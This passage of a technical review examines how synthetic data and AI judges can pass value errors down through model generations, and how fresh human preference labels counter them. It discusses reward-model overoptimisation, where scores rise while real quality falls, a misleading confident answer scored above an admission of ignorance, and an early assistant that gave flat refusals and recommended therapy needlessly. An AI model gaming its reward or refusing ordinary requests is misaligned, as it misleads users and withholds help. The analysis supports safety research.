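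*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) extended the analysis to linear regression with more parameters than training examples, which is closer to how neural networks operate. Each input received one new real label and one synthetic label. For the simplest estimator, which fits the training labels exactly, the best weight for real labels was again 62%. For ridge regression, which penalises large parameters, the best weight was at least 50% under several standard assumptions about the inputs. It was close to 50% when the labels were very noisy and approached 100% when the penalty was strong.

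The rule of giving real labels at least half the weight applies when there are equal numbers of real and synthetic labels, but not in every case. When synthetic examples outnumber real ones ten to one, He and colleagues' formula gives real labels a best weight of only 27%. Garg and colleagues found that the best weight for synthetic labels is zero when a developer collects no new real labels and keeps reusing the original ones.

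Their error formula for the simplest estimator also includes a bias term. This bias arises when there are more parameters than examples, because the training inputs then leave some aspects of the true relationship undetermined. It was the same for every mixing weight and after every round.

### A toy model of an inherited value error

These theorems are mainly about random error. A simple illustration, which does not model any real system, shows what might happen with systematic error.

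For the judge that overrates confident arguments, let e be the probability that a model picks a confident but mistaken argument, minus the probability that people would endorse it after careful thought. Each generation adds a new error b in the same direction. Human labels have training weight h, and we assume for now that they are unbiased.

1. The AI-labelled part of the next training set carries the old error plus the new one, e + b.
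2. The human part carries no error.
3. The next model learns the weighted average, so e(next) = (1 − h)(e + b).

The error settles where the human labels remove as much in each generation as the models add, at (1 − h)b/h. With b = 0.02, or two percentage points per generation, and a first model without the error, it develops as follows:

| Human weight h | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Final level |
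|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.200 | Keeps rising |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

After one generation, the three series barely differ. A developer who tested only one generation could conclude that the human share hardly matters, although the final error is nine times as high at h = 0.1 as at h = 0.5.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general theorem with the same arithmetic in *A Theoretical Perspective*. It bounds the error of models trained on a mixture of original real data and their predecessors' outputs. After i generations, the part of the bound that comes from drift between generations is proportional to (1 − (1 − α)^i)/α, where α is the share of real data. When α is close to zero, this factor grows by about one per generation. For any α above zero, it never exceeds 1/α, which is 10 for a real share of 10%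 and 2 for a share of 50%. The theorem requires "recursive stability", meaning that changing one example in the original data makes little difference to the outputs many generations later.

In Bakshi and Chakraborty's rule, new error comes from sampling, so it shrinks as datasets grow, and any constant human share is eventually enough. In the toy model, new error comes from a judge's leaning towards confidence, which more data do not reduce. The final level therefore stays at 0.18 when h = 0.1, and the human share matters more than the theorem about growing datasets suggests.

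#### When people share the bias

Now suppose that the human raters also overrate confident arguments, by c. The recursion becomes

e(next) = (1 − h)(e + b) + hc

and the error settles at c + (1 − h)b/h. With c = 0.05, the final level is 0.23 at h = 0.1 and 0.07 at h = 0.5. If the developer bans synthetic data altogether, it is still 0.05. No cap removes the part that the models and the raters share.

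#### When models amplify or forget

The toy model also assumes that a model copies the inherited error exactly. If each generation instead multiplies it by a factor a, the recursion with unbiased raters is e(next) = (1 − h)(ae + b). With a = 1.25, the error settles at about 0.027 if h = 0.5, but at h = 0.1 it keeps growing, because each generation multiplies it by 1.125 before adding new error. In this version, the error settles only if the human weight h exceeds a threshold of 1 − 1/a, which is 20% here.

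An inherited trait can also fade without any human data. In the ten-generation owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, the decline in owl answers corresponds to a factor a of about 0.9 per generation. The result might differ if each generation continued training from the previous model instead of restarting from a fresh copy. The right cap depends heavily on a, which nobody can calculate from a theorem about sampling error.

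### Experiments with language models

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* varied the share of synthetic data and the number of training rounds. The researchers fine-tuned openly available Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data containing 0–50% unfiltered synthetic examples. The data covered five tasks, including school mathematics and programming. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data, but fell by 8–15% beyond 30%, even in the larger models. The decline was largest in mathematics.

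This evidence is weak support for a cap on the share of model-generated data. About 180 of the roughly 300 training runs used one model size for one round, and only about 60 continued to a second and third round. The researchers say that confidence scores become unreliable two to three generations before accuracy drops, which is hard to establish in an experiment of at most three rounds. They also describe Shumailov and colleagues' study as work on image generation, although it included language models.

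Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran a much larger test at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, with synthetic shares of 0, 33, 67 and 100%. The synthetic text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or "textbooks" that a model wrote from outlines.

The kind of model-generated text mattered more than its share of the training data. Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given accuracy at predicting held-out text five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large datasets. Raising the rephrased share to 67% made little difference. With model-generated textbooks, a 33% share beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a 67% share did worse than web text alone. A single cap would therefore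 be too strict for rephrased text or too loose for textbooks.

The two studies also found opposite effects of model size. In the Pythia experiments, the 12-billion-parameter model tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as the smallest one. Kang and colleagues found that larger models were less tolerant of a high synthetic share. The difference may come from the stage of training, since Kang and colleagues trained models from scratch and the Pythia researchers fine-tuned already trained ones. Kang and colleagues covered only one generation, and neither study measured values.

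#### A bias that grew over five rounds

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* comes closest to measuring a value error. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them, for five rounds.

The researchers measured how much more often the model correctly recognised a person's profession for one gender than for the other. They combined the differences into one score, with higher scores meaning larger gaps. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields about 25%. The table shows results for the version where each round started from the previous round's model. In one set-up the model continued human openings, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples.

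| Stage | Gap, human openings | MMLU | Gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on biographies | 10.32 | 44.4% | 10.32 | 44.4% |
| After human biographies | 13.18 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| Synthetic round 1 | 15.84 | 42.0% | 16.36 | 40.6% |
| Synthetic round 2 | 15.37 | 39.5% | 18.82 | 38.8% |
| Synthetic round 5 | 19.38 | 32.1% | 13.45 | 24.6% |

The gap widened in the first synthetic round, but with human openings general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU could have missed the widening. The researchers also point out that the model became better at predicting text as the bias grew. This is weaker evidence, because they measured prediction on each round's own training text, which the model had made more predictable.

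After that, the warning is less clear. By the fifth round, MMLU had fallen by ten points in the first set-up, which most developers would notice. In the second, MMLU dropped to chance and the gap returned almost to its starting level, perhaps because a model that has lost most of its knowledge also loses some of its stereotypes.

Restarting each round from an earlier model slowed the growth. With human openings, the gap was 17.92 after five rounds instead of 19.38.

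The experiments did not vary the synthetic share, but the first set-up is still relevant to caps because the gap widened even though nearly half of the text in every round was human. The human openings were the same each time, so they added no new information. Human data also caused some of the bias. Training on the original biographies alone had already raised the score from 10.32 to 13.18, much like the shared bias c in the toy model.

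### Training on synthetic data alone

If a high synthetic share were always harmful, a model trained on nothing else should do badly. *It's All Training* (2026) reports the opposite. Researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They produced it in two stages:

1. A leading commercial-scale model wrote sample answers with reasoning. The researchers used such examples to train two smaller models, one for questions and one for answers.
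2. The smaller models wrote questions and answers about every passage. The researchers varied the type of question, its difficulty, its style and the imagined user, because simply prompting one large model had led to repetitive questions.

They then trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two identical models on human-written text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. The SYNTH model scored 16–17 percentage points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points higher on open questions, even though those two received extra training in following instructions. But it scored lower than other small models on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

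People shaped this corpus even though models wrote it. Wikipedia's editors supplied the facts, and the researchers decided that a fifth of the questions should call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. The model-written reasoning also helped with honesty, and removing it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 9.1 points. A cap on model-generated data would have ruled out this dataset, even though it taught hedging better than much human text does.

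However, the researchers tested only one generation and did not have the new model write the next corpus. They also did not look for value errors passed on from the model that supplied the sample answers. Judging by the toy model's figures after one generation, such a test can reveal little.

*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly et al., 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its theory, the best share of synthetic data depends on how far their distribution is from that of the real data. Synthetic data reduce random error when real data are scarce, but they add bias in proportion to this distance, so the error rises if the share is too small or too large. If the distance is zero, the best share is 100%. Experiments on images, including brain scans, confirmed the pattern for a single round of training.

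For data that teaches values, a sensible cap on the model-generated share depends on how far wrong the model's values are. Measuring that error requires people to check the model's judgments, and without the measurement a developer has no basis for choosing a cap of 20% over 60%.

### Filtering synthetic data instead of capping it

SYNTH's designers controlled what went into the corpus. Other developers let a model write freely and then have a *verifier*, a person or another model, accept or reject each example.

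Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed what happens when every generation trains only on the accepted examples. Their proof concerns linear regression. The verifier has its own belief about the right answer and accepts any example close enough to that belief. In the first rounds, filtering usually helps if the verifier is fairly accurate, because it removes random errors. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's belief, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing:

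expected squared distance after k rounds ≤ ρ^(2k) × initial expected squared distance + sampling noise

The distance is between the model and the verifier's belief. Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, the first part shrinks in every round. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but does not change where it ends up.

In simulations with a biased verifier, the model moved steadily towards the verifier's mistaken belief over 60 rounds. If the bias is small, developers could see the model improve for several generations before it levels off or gets worse, so early improvement is poor evidence that a verifier is sound.

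The same study tested a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on summarising news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, and trained the next model on those. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, scores fluctuated around the starting level. All the summaries used for retraining were synthetic, so a cap on synthetic data would have excluded them, even though they were selected by comparison with summaries people had written.

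Filtering can also cause the model collapse it is supposed to prevent. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that selecting data by narrow criteria, such as those of an organisation with little data of its own, removes the diversity that repeated training needs.

For value errors, the verifier matters more than the share of model-generated data. If the verifier overrates confidence, Yi and colleagues' theorem suggests that the models would come to share its preference, and would do so sooner under strict filtering. If people reliably check the answers, a dataset written entirely by models could be safer than one in which people wrote half the answers and a biased verifier chose the rest.

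### Whether a cap protects values

The best weights of 50 or 62% from research on quality don't apply here, because they balance the random error in a small batch of real data against the error in a previous model's output. The toy model with unbiased raters has no such tradeoff, and the value error keeps falling until h reaches 1. A developer would have to set the limit by comparing that reduction in error with the cost of human labels and with whatever quality synthetic data add.

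A cap is still useful because new human judgments reduce errors in a series of models even when nobody has identified those errors. Neither a provenance record nor a filter can do this alone. But the cap works only if it applies to the data that shape the models' values. A 30% limit on all training text could force a developer to replace good model-written answers with worse human ones while an AI judge continues to supply every preference label. Limiting the judge's share of the labels would address errors in the models' values more directly.

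The limit may also have to apply to each subject separately. In Anthropic's constitutional AI experiment, human comparisons made up 43% of the total, but all of them concerned helpfulness. Only the AI judge labelled harmlessness, so there were no human labels to counter any mistakes it made about harm. A 60% cap on model-generated data across the whole dataset would have allowed this.

None of these experiments varied the human share of preference labels over several generations, which would be the most direct test. Researchers could start with a judge that has a known fault, such as the preference for confidence, and train several series of models from it, with human labels making up 0, 10, 25 or 50% of the training weight in each series. After each generation, people who supplied none of the training labels would compare the model's choices with their own considered judgments. The results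 would give estimates of b and a for that fault. Until then, developers can defend a minimum share of new human labels as a precaution, but not any particular percentage.

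## Collecting new human preferences for each generation

Human re-anchoring requires people to judge the newest model's answers. It differs from maintaining a minimum share of human labels, which a developer could do by training every generation on the same old comparisons. Anthropic and Meta both collected judgments of their newest models' answers between 2022 and 2024, mainly to build better assistants, so most of their evidence is about quality, not values.

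### How a collection round works

Each round starts with choosing the prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers write their own prompts in open-ended conversations with Anthropic's assistant. The crowdworkers chose between two replies at each turn. These prompts resemble ordinary use, but few of them may be relevant to the fault a developer is worried about. A developer looking for a preference for confident arguments would add questions that call for a hedged answer, such as moral dilemmas.

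The current model then writes the answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta took the two answers from different variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. Anthropic kept several versions of its assistant in use at once. Both companies wanted variety, which reinforcement learning tends to reduce.

The choice of raters can give a few people a large influence. At one point, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. The researchers selected people for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. A later check found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, while guessing would have produced 50%. The instructions told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but nobody expected them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

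Instructions can also introduce errors. To find weaknesses, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful one from each pair. These comparisons trained the reward model on what to avoid, but not on what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like, so a flat refusal could score very well. Bai and colleagues think this partly explains why early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Collecting new preferences with the same instructions would have repeated the problem.

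Raters disagree with each other and with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. If every rater has a usual choice and makes it with the same probability each time, that probability is 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reward model that always predicted the usual choice would then match only 80% of individual labels.

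A developer can keep this information by storing each judgment separately. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the MultiPref dataset, which has four judgments for each of 10,461 comparisons, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. If the experts chose a hedged argument and the crowdworkers a confident one, separate labels would preserve a disagreement that a single label would hide. Recording the strength of each preference is useful too. Meta's raters used a four-point scale, and Meta's safety reward model correctly predicted 94.3% of the safety choices they marked "significantly better", but only 55.3% of the near-ties.

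Before training, the developer sets aside part of the new batch as a test set. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch. An old test set is a poor substitute because it can miss improvements on new data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that training a commercial chatbot's reward models on a new batch improved predictions for that batch but made no significant difference on earlier ones. The developer then retrains the reward model and uses it to train the next language model, whose answers the raters judge in the next round.

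### Why old comparisons lose value

Suppose an assistant often makes factual errors, and raters prefer whichever answer has fewer of them. The reward model learns to penalise errors. After training, the assistant rarely makes any, and its answers now differ mainly in how confident they sound. The old comparisons contain little information about that difference, so the reward model must extrapolate. If it overrates confidence, reinforcement learning will make the assistant sound more confident. This is *reward-model overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality that people would recognise levels off or falls.

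Anthropic's reward model made a similar mistake. In the three comparisons it got most confidently wrong on a separate test, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading content higher than an admission of ignorance. One possible reason, according to Bai and colleagues, is that they had trained it only on model-written answers, whereas a person wrote at least the worst of these misleading ones.

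"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" measured overoptimisation by splitting its comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. It then trained an assistant to score highly on one reward model and scored the assistant's answers with both. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This method can't detect a bias that the raters share, because both halves would contain it.

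Anthropic responded by collecting new comparisons from updated assistants roughly every week for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues then trained two assistants with identical settings, one on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage of the project and the other on the same number drawn evenly from the early, middle and latest stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant, even though it was trained on no more data than the first. However, the weekly rounds covered only helpfulness. All 44,000 comparisons about harm came from older models, so there were no fresh human judgments on the subject where value errors may matter most.

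Their final reward model predicted 74% of choices between early answers, 70% between middle-stage answers and 67% between the latest ones. This is weaker evidence that old comparisons go stale, because the model had trained on all three stages. The decline more likely reflects the difficulty of telling good answers apart. Meta noticed something similar with Llama 2, where the share of near-ties grew as the model improved over 14 batches and more than 1.4 million comparisons.

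According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the newest batches for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

*CroCo* (2026) supports using fresh data for DPO. Training EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own answers improved results in 10 of 14 settings, while training it on another model's pairs gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found cases in which answers from a more distant model worked better, so diversity and quality matter too. Both studies compared unrelated models. Comparisons from an earlier version of the same model may stay useful longer, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asks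 only that preference data come from the current family of models.

### Repeated rounds in a controlled test

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle four times with a large reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the large model compared the current language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those choices and used it to train a language model with 410 million parameters. Because they could score any answer with the large reward model, they could see when a higher score from the small one no longer meant a better answer.

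In the first round, language models that moved far from their starting point received negative scores from the stand-in. By the fourth round, this no longer happened when each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design.

Training the small reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together gave the best results, so old comparisons are still worth keeping even though they lose some of their value. Meta similarly found that old answers were worth keeping. When it trained the third version of Llama 2 only on selected answers from the second, the model became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

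Restarting the language model from the same fine-tuned copy each time was also the safest choice, because a model that continued training from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a commercial-scale version of this approach for a model that operates computers. Each iteration starts from the same checkpoint and uses refreshed fine-tuning data that includes new human demonstrations. But updated teacher models also write some of the demonstrations, so their faults could still return through the data.

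Wolf and colleagues' stand-in for human raters had the same preferences in every round, and the small reward model came to match those preferences more closely. Repeated rounds with human raters should also bring the reward model closer to the raters' choices, including their mistakes.

### How repeated selection amplifies a preference

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this process for a single model that learns from its own outputs. The model produces K candidates, and a person picks one. A reward r describes the person's taste, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model trains only on the picks, and the average of e^r rises in every round:

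new average ≥ old average + ((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r among the current model's outputs, and r_max is the highest reward of any output the first model can produce. The average therefore rises as long as some outputs have a higher reward than others. In the long run, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. With very many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the first model, so the penalty shrinks with each round.

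This is good news if r measures what people would endorse after careful thought, but quick choices may be biased. Suppose that raters slightly favour confident arguments, picking them over equally good hedged ones 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. If the first model writes equal numbers of both, the confident share after ten rounds is about 73% with two candidates per choice and 88% with very many. The bias grows because each round selects from outputs that earlier rounds have already selected, whereas in the toy model the raters' bias c passed to the models at its original size.

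Mixing in real data limits this growth. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the synthetic share is below 1/K, which is 50% with two candidates and 25% with four. The average of e^r still remains above its starting level.

They illustrated both results with small images from ten categories. A classifier replaced the human and favoured images it could classify confidently. Although this rule did not specify any category, some categories became much more common than others over repeated rounds. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

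### When models train on each other's data

Companies also train on text from other companies' models, and the people who selected that text may have had different preferences. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) showed that when two models exchange data, selecting more data by human preference can lower a model's alignment in the long run.

Each of the two models has a training set that consists of real data, unselected synthetic data and synthetic data that people have selected. Some of the synthetic data comes from the other model. Each model has its own users, whose preferences define its reward. A model's alignment, written J, is the average reward of its outputs on a chosen set of test inputs.

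The two models settle at a unique stable point if the share of real data in each training set exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1. The threshold depends on the models, so the theorem gives no general percentage. Above it, their alignment differs from that of models trained only on real data by an amount at most proportional to the synthetic share. The proof assumes that each model's training loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

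Now suppose that the developer of model 1 increases λ, the share of its data that people have selected. At the stable point, the two models' alignment changes at these rates:

self-influence on model 1 = ⟨∇J₁, S₁g⟩ / (1 − λ)

cross-influence on model 2 = ⟨∇J₂, S₂Cg⟩ / (1 − λ)

Here g is the direction in which the selected data push model 1's parameters, and ∇J₁ and ∇J₂ are the directions that would most improve each model's alignment. The angle brackets give a positive number when two directions point broadly the same way and a negative one when they point broadly opposite ways. The matrix C converts a change in model 1 into the resulting change in model 2. S₁ and S₂ add the feedback between the models, which occurs because model 2 trains on model 1's new outputs and model 2's outputs then alter model 1.

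This feedback can reverse a push that looks helpful. In a constructed example with a text model and an image model, people's selections push the text model in the direction (1, −1), and only the first number counts towards its alignment. After feedback through the image model, S₁ turns the push into (−0.5, −2.5), so alignment falls. The example illustrates the formula but is a poor guide to real systems. With these numbers, repeated training would never reach the stable point, because part of any deviation from it grows by about 64% each time it passes through both models.

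A simulation with 24 parameters per model is more convincing. Extra selected data for model 1 improved both models when they influenced each other weakly. When the influence was strong, the extra data still improved model 1 but harmed model 2.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two image generators, one rewarded for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Each training set was half real images and half selected synthetic ones. They then added 2,000 selected synthetic images to the 8,000 images in the first model's training set. This raised that model's final reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. The addition also reduced the share of real images from 50% to 40%, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of selection.

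The evidence for language models is more limited. Two small models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, were trained only on each other's data. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the other's kind of text. A harmful exchange of data between models might therefore go unnoticed if the test inputs differ from the training data. In all of the experiments, formulas rather than people supplied the preferences used to make the selections.

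Still, the result is a reason for developers to be careful with data that another company describes as "human-selected". If that company's raters liked confident arguments, adding more of its data would strengthen the fault that a new collection round is supposed to correct. The selection entry in a provenance record would help developers trace such data.

### Whether new preferences change a model's values

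Even well-chosen comparisons may have limited influence, because preference training comes after supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. A "value" in this study is a stance on a public issue, which is narrower than a standard for judging arguments.

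Fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made neutral answers 38 percentage points more likely, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca made supportive answers 15 points more likely. Each change was toward the most common stance in the dataset, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets contain answers from GPT-3.5, so knowing which model wrote the data would not have been enough to predict the result.

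The researchers then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, including Anthropic's human comparisons from 2022. On climate change, one dataset made supportive answers 20 points more likely under the usual reinforcement-learning method, PPO, and 27 points more likely under SimPO, a relative of DPO. These shifts make the researchers' description of the effect on stances as minimal to none a little too strong. Most other changes were smaller, probably because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style.

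To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then always marked the same side as preferred. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When the opposed answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO changed support by no more than two points either way, because it penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

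Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* supports the importance of fine-tuning in much larger models. The researchers gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

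Renewing the preference data alone is probably not enough. If an earlier model wrote the fine-tuning answers and they all sound confident, the new model will already favour that style before any rater sees its answers. Model-written examples can make up a large part of the fine-tuning data. For Llama 3, Meta collected new human comparisons in all six rounds, but human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data, and models generated more than 2.7 million coding examples.

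Deleting the bad examples may not solve the problem either, since Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing fine-tuning examples with unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. In a more thorough round, people would also write or correct some of the answers the model imitates, and the developer would test whether this changes the model's judgments.

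Each comparison needs a clear contrast in values, which can be missing when both answers come from the current model. If that model has become confident about everything, raters will see two confident arguments and have no way to favour a hedged one. The developer could add a hedged answer from a person, an older version or the same model under a different system prompt, so that raters can express the preference the round is meant to teach. Because such answers are less typical of the current model, most of the other pairs can still come from it, to keep the reward model accurate on the current model's usual answers.

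### How often to collect

A developer with a fixed supply of human labels can spread them over every generation or save them for occasional large rounds. The toy recursion, in which human labels with weight h remove part of the inherited error, can compare the two. One developer uses h = 0.1 in every generation. The other uses h = 0.5 in every fifth generation and no human labels in between. If all training sets are the same size, both use the same number of labels over five generations. With b = 0.02 and unbiased raters, their errors eventually follow this pattern:

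| Generation | Error with h = 0.1 every time | Error with h = 0.5 every fifth time |
|---|---|---|
| Large collection | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1 later | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 later | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 later | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 4 later | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Next large collection | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The occasional rounds give a lower average error, 0.14 instead of 0.18, and the same maximum. If a developer saves the labels for every k-th generation and gives them a weight of kh, the error cycles between (1 − kh)b/h and (1 − h)b/h. The maximum doesn't depend on k, so in this model a longer interval lowers the average without raising the maximum, as long as kh is no more than 1.

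That advantage depends on each generation copying the inherited error exactly. If errors fade by a tenth per generation, the steady schedule settles at about 0.095, while the five-generation schedule cycles between 0.058 and 0.107, peaking higher. If errors grow by 5% per generation, the steady schedule settles at 0.33, while the five-generation schedule cycles between 0.15 and 0.27.

Large rounds are also riskier. If the developer with the five-generation schedule misses one collection, the error climbs from 0.18 to 0.28 before the next one. Missing one under the steady schedule raises it only to 0.20. A faulty instruction, such as Anthropic's request for the more harmful reply, would affect five generations' worth of labels at once. People's preferences may also change during a long interval.

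The toy model also leaves out overoptimisation, which can develop while a single generation is being trained. A developer who saves labels for a large collection should still divide them among several rounds, so that people see the model's answers as they change. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that about three rounds bring most of the benefit, although they used small models and simulated raters. *FLOORA* (2026), on a model for architectural design, recommends tracking performance during collection to see when more expert feedback stops helping. Its gains generally shrank as the data grew, but one of the largest came with the last batch, so stopping after one disappointing round could be a mistake.

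Contracts and scheduling limit how quickly a developer can react. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer discards a larger share of the data from them than from later weeks. Companies may also have to book specialist raters weeks in advance, so a developer who waits for a visible fault before ordering new labels may train another generation before they arrive.

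The best time for a large collection of human preferences is during the training of a model that the developer plans to release widely or use as the judge for later generations. In the five-generation schedule, a model trained just before a large collection has nearly twice the error of one trained with the new labels.

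## Whether human judgments are still independent of AI

New human labels correct a model's error only if the people who give them don't share it. Anthropic collected its early comparisons before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and few raters had used a chatbot by then. Raters today may paste in a chatbot's verdict, or may have picked up some of its opinions through ordinary use. Their answers also shift from one week to the next, which makes it harder to know what to train the model toward.

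### Raters who submit a chatbot's answer

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models. The researchers paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. A classifier trained on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries attributed 33–46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model, depending on the classification threshold. The sample was tiny. Summarising is also tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so raters who only have to choose between two answers have less reason to use one.

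*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses much better data. It matches the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their work on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT for at least one study, it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. The true rate could be higher, because most of them also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower on Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

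A low average is only partly reassuring for preference data. The heaviest 5% of users produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and developers sometimes rely on very few raters. When about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, each contributed about 4% of the data on average, so one habitual chatbot user among them could have noticeably affected it. ChatGPT also supplied an attitude, preference or other answer that was supposed to be personal in 55% of assisted submissions.

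The share of respondents who use a language model varies greatly by platform. From a mid-2025 survey of 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) estimates that under 10% of respondents on Prolific used one, compared with over 80% on MTurk. Even on one platform, estimates vary with the task and the method. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that repeatedly saw obvious chatbot answers, in up to 45% of submissions. None of these figures comes from the data companies that AI developers hire, so the rate among professional raters could be quite different.

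#### Countermeasures and their error rates

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Prolific that combined a direct request with showing the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. However, among the summaries that looked human, those by workers who had received the direct request contained fewer of the essential keywords. Xu and Malkin found that blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on MTurk.

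Software can detect fully automated respondents fairly well. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study in which Prolific's own checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and hasn't let outside researchers test the checker. With only 124 human surveys in the test, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, on a platform where fewer than 1% of respondents are machines, the checker would flag more people than machines.

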